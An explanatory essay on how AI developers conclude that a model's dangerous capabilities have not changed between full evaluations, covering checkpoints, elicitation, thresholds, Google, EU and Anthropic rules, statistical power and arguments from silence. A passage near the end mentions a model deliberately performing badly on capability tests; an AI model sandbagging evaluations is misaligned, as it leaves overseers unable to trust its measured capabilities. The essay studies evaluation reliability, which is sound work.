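# Inferring that an AI model's dangerous capabilities have not changed between sparse evaluations

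## What is compared when a model is said not to have changed

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, usually the ability to help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or automate AI research. The most thorough tests take weeks and need outside experts, and the models change more often than that. So a developer tests one version thoroughly, keeps training it, runs a few quick tests on the newer version (or none), and concludes that nothing important has changed. The case for releasing the newer version then relies on the old test and that conclusion. How far the conclusion can be trusted depends on which things the developer compared and what it meant by "no change", which has at least five possible meanings.

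### Checkpoints

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. A checkpoint, which many developers call a "snapshot", is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. Post-training then makes it a usable assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Both stages produce checkpoints, and training can branch into separate versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that exists alongside the main one during training. After release,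 the developer may post-train the model again and release the update under a new name or the old one.

A model's name is therefore a poor guide to what has stayed the same. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts two checkpoints as the same model if their base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run. This is a sensible way to group checkpoints, and Google adds that it will test new versions further. But a model can still count as the same after months of post-training that make it much better at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. A useful comparison has to specify a later checkpoint and the baseline checkpoint, which is the last one that had a full evaluation.

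Published documents are often imprecise about which versions of a model are being compared. xAI ran every test in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final" checkpoint, which leaves open what changed between that checkpoint and the final one. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the results come from the deployed checkpoint unless the card notes otherwise, but the outside testers had an early snapshot. Anthropic's experts mostly probed an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic judged representative, while some of the automated biology tests ran on the final one. The baseline can also change. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6* card that the figures for older models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ from the figures in earlier cards. A reader comparing two cards may therefore be looking at two different checkpoints under one name. The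 choice of baseline is sometimes explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model to compare with, because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists.

### Why most checkpoints get a light test or none

A full evaluation is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests, including work by human experts and a serious effort to get the model's best performance. A light-weight evaluation is a cheaper, mostly automated set of tests that helps the developer decide whether the model needs a full evaluation.

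These comparisons differ widely in the time and resources they need. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives rough timings. Comparisons on mostly automated benchmarks take days. Tests of the particular skills that experts think are bottlenecks for attackers take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. The most realistic studies have novices attempt a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much it helps. The Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run them for every model.

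Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how much labour testing can take. For one biology exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models, gave them 16 hours, and had independent experts grade the results. Another test compared the model with 57 human participants. Separate panels of experts rated how useful the model was in planning an attack. The company says it may omit the most laborious studies for a model that does not push the frontier, since they would be unlikely to change its conclusion. That is reasonable, but it requires the company to judge first how much the new model has changed, which is the question at issue.

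Developers sometimes release or announce new versions within weeks of each other. Claude Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 after six weeks, with a 244-page system card, according to the blogger Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. The Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after the wide release of Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* puts the length of Argon's safety and security report at 217 pages. Training produces many more versions than those released to the public.

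Developers' policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore allow lighter tests between full evaluations, under conditions described in the next section. Some developers evaluate a checkpoint near the end of training, then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described these techniques as "not yet reliable".

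### Capability, score and propensity

A capability is something a model can do. Nobody observes it directly. What an evaluator observes is a score on certain tasks, on a certain day, with certain tools. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a capability as a hidden quantity that explains success across many tasks, and they start from a standard formula in the theory of testing:

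P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A score is the average success over the tasks the evaluator chose. If a = 1, the same model with θ = 0 scores about 73% on tasks of difficulty −1 and about 27% on tasks of difficulty +1.

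The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one developer using three rules. The developer counted a hacking exercise as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, often allowed only one attempt on tests of self-improvement, and took the consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts. A reader who did not know which rule was used could think the two scores came from very different models.

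A modest fix to a test can reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one. The company did not think that either model had become meaningfully more or less dangerous.

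Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A strong model scores low if elicitation is weak. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which the research organisation METR collected developers' commitments on elicitation, quotes OpenAI's position that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Two equal scores therefore indicate equal capabilities only if the evaluators came about equally close to the model's full capability both times.

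*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's propensities, which are what it tends to do, from its capabilities, which are what it can do. More capability never hurts on a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A timid model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the last, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. The researchers model this by multiplying the rising curve above by a falling one, so that success peaks inside a band. If the upper edge of the band goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

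Refusal is the propensity that causes the most trouble when measuring dangerous capabilities. A model that declines to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test even if it knows as much as it did before. Anthropic found that several of its biology tests were prone to this problem and took some of the scores from the helpful-only version of the model instead. If an update makes a model both more skilled and more likely to refuse, the two effects can cancel, and the unchanged score is then no evidence that the capability is unchanged.

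### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which the developer considers the risk severe unless it adds safeguards. Developers usually describe it by its effects in the world. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for instance, if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. No test score is equivalent to that description, so a developer has to decide which results would suggest that the threshold is near. Google sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below the capability threshold, to allow for models that reach the dangerous level before the next full evaluation. The gap between the two thresholds is called the safety buffer.

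### An invented record

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, helps show what a claim of no change involves. A developer runs a full evaluation, including 200 cyber tasks, on its January checkpoint, K1. In May it runs a lightweight test on that month's checkpoint. In September it runs the same 200 tasks on checkpoint K2.

| Month | Checkpoint | Test | Solved | Share | 95% confidence interval |
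|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | K1 (baseline) | 200 cyber tasks in a full evaluation | 62 | 31% | 25% to 37% |
| May | May checkpoint | light test of 50 tasks | 15 | 30% | 17% to 43% |
| September | K2 | the same 200 tasks as K1 | 66 | 33% | 26% to 40% |

The last column shows the sampling uncertainty in each share. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different share, and the standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p of n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.3 percentage points for K1. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, and intervals built this way contain the true share in about 95 cases out of 100. They account only for chance in the selection of tasks, so poor elicitation or many refusals would not widen them.

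### Five meanings of "no change"

Suppose that the developer of K1 and K2 now wants to write that the model's cyber capabilities have not changed. It could mean any of these:

1. The model is the same.
2. The tests detected no difference.
3. Any difference is smaller than a stated margin.
4. The model is still below the capability threshold.
5. The model never rose above the threshold in between.

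A developer can check whether two models are the same by comparing their files, without any statistics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announcement applies an alignment finding about Mythos 5 to Fable 5 because they are "the same underlying model". This inference is good for properties that depend only on the weights. It is weaker for what users encounter, because the two products have different safeguards, which are the reason there are two products. The inference doesn't apply to K1 and K2, which are different checkpoints.

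Whether tests detect a difference depends on the tests as much as on the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below that of Mythos 5, "within error bars". This may be because the models are nearly equal, or because the test was too imprecise to distinguish them. A developer who wanted to find no difference could use fewer tasks, which would widen the error bars.

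A claim that any change is within a margin commits the developer to more. Before the test, the developer must set the largest difference that will still count as no material change, and then use an equivalence test to show that the real difference is smaller. Developers' wording often suggests this kind of claim without giving a number. When Anthropic wrote that the shifts on the virology test were not "meaningful differences", it made a judgement about size but did not say how large a shift would have been meaningful.

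A model can change a good deal and still be below the threshold. Anthropic reports modest gains for Mythos 5.1 over its predecessors in chemistry and biology and, in the same passage, that the model does not cross CB-2. This can be true of one release after another while the distance to the threshold shrinks. Evidence that a model has changed by less than some margin supports the claim that it is still below the threshold, provided that the baseline checkpoint was below the threshold by more than that margin. But knowing only that the model is still below the threshold does not support the claim that it has changed by less than the margin.

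The last claim covers the whole period, so September's result is not enough to establish it. Comparing K1 with K2 gives the net change between two dates. A checkpoint in July might have been much better at hacking, and the developer's own staff might have used it for weeks before further training removed the skill. Evidence about July has to come from between January and September, and the invented record has 50 tasks from May. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and considers the trend as well as the final result, which helps for those snapshots.

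K2 solved four more tasks than K1. Which of the five claims may the developer make?

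## Rules that let a no-change finding replace a full evaluation

What counts as no change depends partly on how the developer wants to use the finding. Google can use a finding of no material change to release an updated model based on an earlier full evaluation. A company that follows the EU's code of practice can use one to skip a six-monthly report, or to release a model without having outside experts test it. Anthropic can now use one mainly to avoid publishing a separate risk analysis. The rules for these uses have different baselines and allow different amounts of change, and K2 would pass some of them more easily than others.

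### Deciding whether an update needs a full evaluation

Google's framework requires a full evaluation, which the company calls a "critical capability assessment", before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. Google can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access. A later version of the same model needs another full evaluation only if it has changed enough. To find out, Google carries out a "material capability change assessment", which works roughly like this:

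1. A post-training run ends, and Google selects checkpoints to assess.
2. Google compares them with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. It considers where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.
3. Google decides whether the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
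4. If it does, Google decides whether the increase could materially undermine the reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable. At this point it may run light-weight versions of its dangerous-capability tests.
5. If the answer is yes both times, the new version needs a full evaluation. Otherwise the old one stands.

The second condition is sensible. A version that has become much better at translating Finnish has improved materially, but that is no reason to repeat the weapons tests. However, Google uses general benchmarks to decide whether the first condition is met, and extra training on software vulnerabilities might hardly affect those scores. The tests that would reveal the new skill are optional, though Google can still run them, and a careful evaluator would.

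It is also unclear how large an increase has to be before it counts. Google's example of a material increase is a version that reaches a critical capability level when the previous version had not. If Google went by that example alone, a model could use up most of its safety buffer and still show no material change. A no-change finding would then mean only that the model is still below that level.

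The alert thresholds offer some protection against this. Google may move them, or test more often, if models are improving so fast that the buffer looks too small. But it may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. The framework gives no figure for a material increase and does not name the person or committee that decides. Under these rules, Google could release K2 based on January's evaluation.

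### Skipping reports and outside tests

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code written by independent experts. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

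The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Afterwards the company can rely on "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points. The company chooses these points and has to justify them. They might be dates, stages of development, amounts of training compute or a wider group of users. The lighter tests do not have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, which include elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker's and qualified staff with enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests). If a light test, an incident or the monitoring of real use turns up something worrying, the company has to investigate further.

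A light test that finds no change helps keep the old assessment in force. Once a company has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined", it must update its report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can all be grounds. If the company changed the model deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before putting the new version on the market, although it may reuse any parts of the old one that are still appropriate.

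#### The six-month waiver

If a model is among the most capable that a company has on the market, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months. It can skip the update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report. Affordances are the resources available to a model, such as tools and computing power.

The word "materially" appears elsewhere in the same measure but not in this exemption. Read literally, the exemption covers only a model with the same weights and the same tools, so K2 would not qualify. On a looser reading, a company could ignore small changes, and the AI Office might hear nothing about K2 for another six months. The "and/or" could also mean that one unchanged item is enough, which would be strange because a model with new hacking skills and the same tools would be exempt. The code includes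 an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, which favours requiring all three items to be unchanged, but it does not specify a test for showing that they are.

#### Similarly safe or safer models

The code has a more detailed rule for comparing one model with another. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a given risk, if three conditions hold:

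- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that risk has materially increased.

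The second condition comes closest to a statistical standard. It applies only to improvements, which makes sense because a model that has become worse at designing viruses is not a safety problem. It is also stricter than it looks, because it covers every benchmark. Suppose two models are equally capable, and the newer one has an even chance of scoring higher by luck on each of ten independent benchmarks. The chance that it scores higher on none of them is 1 in 1,024, so without some tolerance, almost no model would pass.

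The code provides that tolerance through the margin of error and by letting companies disregard minor increases that bring no material increase in risk. But it also tells them to allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which reduces the tolerance. It gives no figures for any of these.

If we treat the results for K1 and K2 as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. But an error of 4.7 points is hard to call negligible, so 200 tasks are probably too few if the rule requires the error itself to be small. The rule could also be read as requiring only that the gap be smaller than the error, but that would make a less precise test easier to pass. The requirement for a safety margin supports the stricter reading, since it means a company should be more cautious when it is less certain.

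A company that can show that its model is similarly safe or safer gets several exemptions:

- It does not need outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- It does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model for monitoring that risk after release.
- It can skip the six-monthly updates, if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified.
- It does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

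A provider that makes a no-change finding must still assess the model and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies, so the AI Office can check the comparison. The public may be unable to check it, because the finding removes both the outside tests and the published summary.

### Findings with a time limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, had the most definite rule of this kind. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

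- The model performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, which the policy defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, it needed no further testing, unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Tripling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms increases effective compute ninefold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

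The fourfold figure was less exact than it appears because the policy applied it to test performance, which is measured in scores rather than compute. Anthropic therefore had to estimate how much scores usually rise when effective compute increases fourfold.

The six-month limit was cruder, and Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure the effect of fine-tuning. But a time limit is hard to dispute. K2 came eight months after K1, so under this rule a new comprehensive assessment would have been due in July, however similar the scores were.

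The limit was originally three months. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that the extra time produced better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. It also admitted that some earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A rushed full evaluation gives a poor baseline for later comparisons.

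The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July does not include the fourfold figure or the limit on accumulated fine-tuning. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between these reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment, and the automation of research. The policy does not define "significantly".

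The comparison decided whether a model got a comprehensive assessment under the old policy, but under the new one it decides when the public gets to read an analysis. Each Risk Report must include capability evaluations for the models it covers, but the new policy doesn't specify an amount of change that requires a new full evaluation.

The next Risk Report still has to cover the model, which limits the delay. A report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could go about seven months without being covered. K2 would almost certainly not be covered until the next report, because a two-point gain is hard to describe as significant.

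### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer updates K1 five times, and each update raises the share of cyber tasks the model solves by three percentage points, from 31% at the start to 46% after the fifth update. The developer will find only a small change each time if it compares each version with the one before, but will find a 15-point change by the fifth update if it compares each version with K1.

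Google's rule handles a series of small improvements well because the baseline is the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, and it stays fixed until the next assessment. Anthropic's old rule worked the same way. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model joins the comparison once it has a system card or other public analysis, so the baseline can rise with each release. Five modest improvements in a row might then never trigger a separate analysis.

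Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The word "clearly" is vague, but each later frontier model is compared with the same one.

In the EU code, a reference model must normally have completed a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. But the code does not expressly prevent a company from taking a model that qualified as similarly safe and using it as the reference for the next model. A chain of such comparisons could let small increases in risk build up. The company must also have no reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable. This condition would presumably stop the chain at some point, but it is hard to say where.

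Models that were on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as reference models without a full assessment under the code. This gave companies something to compare their first new models with, but it means that a reference model may never have had the kind of evaluation that the comparison is supposed to replace. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the assessment it skipped.

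### Who makes the decision

| Rule | Baseline | What the developer compares | Change allowed | Who decides | What the finding saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 framework | Last checkpoint with a critical capability assessment | Origin, size, general benchmarks, sometimes light dangerous-capability tests | Anything short of a "material" increase that could undermine the safety case | Google | A new full evaluation |
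| European Commission, six-month waiver | The model at the time of the last report | Capabilities, propensities, affordances | None, if read literally | The company, which answers to the AI Office | A six-monthly report |
| European Commission, similarly safe models | A reference model | Risk scenarios, all relevant benchmark scores, known differences | A "negligible" margin of error and minor increases | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | Outside tests, six-monthly reports, a public summary |
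| Anthropic, 2025 policy (replaced) | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Automated tests and time elapsed | Less than fourfold effective compute and less than six months | Anthropic, with discretion for its Responsible Scaling Officer | A new comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Overall capability, with no set method | Anything less than "significantly more capable" | Anthropic | A separate published analysis before the next Risk Report |

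In every case, the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and approves each Risk Report with the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can request an outside review of a report. Anthropic also pays for a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but the check does not cover whether its judgements were right.

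The EU code gives a regulator more information, because a company's report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. That description would be a good place to commit to a margin. For example, the developer of K1 could write in January that its case would fail if a later checkpoint solved more than 40% of the 200 tasks, and anyone with access to the report could check K2 against that figure. But the code doesn't require the conditions to be numerical.

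American law also leaves much of this to developers. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' frameworks have been a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and a developer that counts fewer modifications as substantial will have to publish fewer reports.

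### The case for lighter testing

Full evaluations take long enough that developers have a good argument for not running one on every version. The EU code's figure of 20 business days for each kind of test is four working weeks, so a company that released a model every six weeks would spend two-thirds of its time on each kind. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that concentrating the strictest safeguards on the riskiest models allows more flexibility with the others. Under a similar principle in the EU code, companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

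*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, also describes the safer-model rule as one of the clauses that keep the code focused on the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the training compute at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Many of those models will be well behind the best ones.

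Developers can also defend some of the vague wording. When Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in 2024, it argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often. A precise number without evidence can also be worse than an honest judgement. Anthropic's earlier policy required a sixfold safety buffer, which it dropped in the same change because the science was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be.

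But this is a better argument against permanent numerical margins than against numerical margins in general. A developer can choose a margin for one comparison, explain it, and choose a different one next time. It should decide what "material" means before looking at the scores, but none of the current rules clearly requires this. Two evaluators could both follow the rules and disagree about whether K2's 33% calls for a full evaluation.

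Skipping a full evaluation is efficient only if the light test reliably identifies the versions that need one. If the test misses such a version, the developer skips the full evaluation when it is most needed.

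## When finding no difference is evidence that there is none

A light test that finds no difference between two checkpoints supports a claim of no change only if it would probably have caught a change. If a smoke alarm has a flat battery, its silence is no evidence that the kitchen is safe. Similarly, an evaluation log with no record of a dangerous version is evidence that there was none only if such a version would probably have been recorded.

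### What a null result is worth

A null result is one that shows no difference. How much it should raise an evaluator's confidence depends on two properties of the test. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test flags a material change when there has been none. The power is the chance that it flags a material change when there has been one. Together they give the likelihood ratio of a null result:

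likelihood ratio = P(null result if no change) / P(null result if material change) = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − power)

The evaluator multiplies her earlier odds of "no change" by this ratio. Suppose she starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the power is 40%, the ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and her probability of no change rises to 61%. If the power is 95%, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the probability rises to 95%. This simplified example considers only no change and a change of one material size, but the same logic holds in more realistic cases.

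| Power of the test | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Belief in "no change", starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 61% | 28% |
| 70% | 3.2 | 76% | 44% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 83% |

The last column may be more realistic for a model after eight months of further training, since developers train models to improve them.

In the invented record, suppose the developer of K1 and K2 considers a rise of ten percentage points material. May's light test of 50 tasks had about a 40% chance of flagging such a rise, and September's test of 200 tasks had about a 70% chance. A 95% chance would require nearly 500 tasks per checkpoint, if the developer treats the two sets of results as independent.

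The actual score is more informative than the fact that the difference was not statistically significant. May's score of 30% was about three times as likely if nothing had changed as if the model had improved by ten points, so the evidence for no change was somewhat stronger than the table suggests. But if the May checkpoint had solved 21 tasks (42%), the difference would still not have been significant, and that score would have been about three times as likely after a ten-point rise as after no change. The developer could then have truthfully reported "no significant difference" even though the data favoured a change.

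Medical researchers have made this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) discusses a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators reported a calculation that they needed 1,800 patients, but the trial had only 100. This gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The trial belongs in the top row of the table, where a null result provides no evidence that there is no difference.

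Altman and Bland's other main example is a group of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five trials found a statistically significant effect, but the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most individual trials looked negative. A developer that runs a small test every month could make the same error by treating a series of null results as repeated confirmation that capabilities have not changed. It should combine the scores, since a steady rise may be too small for any one test to detect.

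Altman and Bland's later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), advises readers to look at the range of differences that the data allow. For K1 and K2, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 11. If ten points is material, September's result doesn't rule out a material change.

### Changes that a test would miss

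Rare successes are harder to rule out. Suppose a model could never carry out a certain attack before, but now succeeds in 2% of attempts. The chance that it fails all 200 attempts in a test is under 2%, so 200 failures would be strong evidence against that change. If it instead now succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance of 200 failures is 82%, and the likelihood ratio in favour of no change is only 1.2. That success rate could still matter if attackers can make thousands of attempts and easily recognise a success.

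*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about tests that find no harmful output. A clean record is good evidence when harm is common enough for testers to expect some, and a larger test makes it good evidence at lower rates too. But if the confirmation procedure has a 1% false-positive rate, a harmful output that testers can reproduce has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the capability, so it should outweigh an unchanged average.

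Power calculations also assume that the evaluators bring out what the model can do. Suppose a test has 95% power with good elicitation, but there is a 20% chance that the evaluators' prompts and tools fail to bring out the new skill. If they fail, a changed model looks just like an unchanged one, which gets a null result 95% of the time. The overall chance of missing the change is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95%, or 23%, so a null result raises a 50% belief that nothing has changed to 81% instead of 95%. More tasks would help very little, because even a test that never missed a properly elicited skill would only raise that belief to 83%. The evaluators would do better to spend the money on elicitation.

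*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. Showing that a capability has not changed is somewhat easier, because the comparison still holds if evaluators underestimate both checkpoints equally. But new training can produce skills that need new prompts or tools to reveal them, so evaluators may underestimate the later checkpoint by more.

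The model could also cause the error by deliberately performing badly on capability tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case in which this possibility adds an "unmeasurable error" to every statement about capability. It proposes controls that don't depend on capability measurements, such as checking the code an AI agent produces. This is sensible where such controls exist, but it replaces the claim that capabilities haven't changed and provides no evidence for it.

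### The argument from silence

Outside readers usually see only a developer's account of its tests. If that account mentions no dangerous checkpoint, they may have to judge whether this is evidence that there was none. Historians call this kind of inference the argument from silence. Langlois and Seignobos, in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), trace it to the everyday thought, "If it were true, we should have heard of it." They accept the argument only where somebody would have observed the event and written it down, and where the document would have survived.

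Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains how the philosopher Timothy McGrew put these conditions into numbers. The first is the probability that a writer noticed the event if it happened, the second that he recorded it if he noticed it, and the third that the record survived and historians know of it if he made one. Their product plays the same role as power. Silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79% if each of the three is 0.9, but to less than 60% if each is 0.67.

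Suppose the developer of K1 and K2 publishes a log with entries for January, May and September, and a reader wants to know whether the July checkpoint was unusually good at hacking.

The log has no test for July, so staff would have noticed a change in dangerous capabilities only if they happened to use that checkpoint for work that would reveal it. The developer may have skipped the test because the evaluators were busy or the software broke, so the gap doesn't show that there was nothing to find. Langlois and Seignobos warn against a similar assumption, that lost manuscripts contained nothing interesting.

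**Would they have recorded it?** An automated test can save its own results, but an engineer who finds a checkpoint surprisingly good at breaking into a test server may mention it only to a colleague, especially if the log has no place for informal observations.

**Would the record have been kept and shown?** Langlois and Seignobos point out that authorities often prevent the publication of inconvenient facts. Historians who forget this may read the lack of recorded complaints as a sign that peasants in the "good old times" were content. A developer also has reasons to publish reassuring results. Suppose it runs a test with 40% power three times, on fresh tasks each time, and publishes one null result if it gets any. Even if the model has materially changed, the developer has a 94% chance of getting at least one null result. A reader who was 50% confident that the model had not changed should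 therefore be only 52% confident after seeing the published result, but a reader who didn't know about the other runs would be 61% confident.

The absence of a report is even weaker evidence when the information passes through several people. Milstead's main case is a Victorian argument that the early bishop Papias didn't know the gospels of Luke and John, because the historian Eusebius doesn't report that Papias mentioned them. All three questions apply to Papias and again to Eusebius. If each of the six probabilities is 0.95, the argument is about as strong as one with three probabilities of 0.9. If each is 0.6, it is almost worthless. Similarly, a system card that summarises an outside tester's report will mention a problem only if the tester notices and reports it and the developer then includes it.

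If something is missing from a systematic record, that can still be good evidence that it did not exist or happen. Langlois and Seignobos argue that because the *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register, mentioned every province of the Empire, a province missing from it did not exist at the time. An evaluation log could support a similar inference if the developer decided in advance which checkpoints to test, recorded every run (including failed and cancelled runs), and let an outsider check the log against its computing records. Readers could then notice a missing entry. With a looser log, a reader who sees no bad results for a month can't tell whether any tests were run.

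### Net change and no change

Even a powerful test and a complete log may answer the wrong question. An average can hide gains in one skill behind losses in another. Suppose the 200 cyber tasks divide like this:

| Skill | Tasks | K1 solved | K2 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software vulnerabilities | 80 | 16 | 34 |
| Breaking weak encryption | 60 | 26 | 16 |
| Moving through a network | 60 | 20 | 16 |
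| Total | 200 | 62 | 66 |

The total rises by two percentage points, while success at finding vulnerabilities more than doubles. An attacker who needs vulnerabilities gets a much better tool, even though the model has become worse at encryption.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let cᵢ(t) be the model's level in skill i at time t, and let m be the number of skills. The net change in the average is

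(1/m) × Σᵢ [cᵢ(September) − cᵢ(January)]

and this can be zero even if many of its terms are large. The claim that there was never a material increase is stronger:

cᵢ(t) − cᵢ(January) < margin, for every skill i and every time t from January to September

The second claim also excludes a temporary rise in July. Models gain and lose the ability to answer individual questions during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that 6.4% to 56.1% of questions, depending on the model, were solved by some checkpoint but not by the final one.

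The claim the developer needs depends on the decision it is making. If it is only deciding whether to release K2, it can ignore a temporary rise in July but not the gain in finding vulnerabilities. The rise also matters if the developer's own staff used the July checkpoint or if somebody could have stolen a copy.

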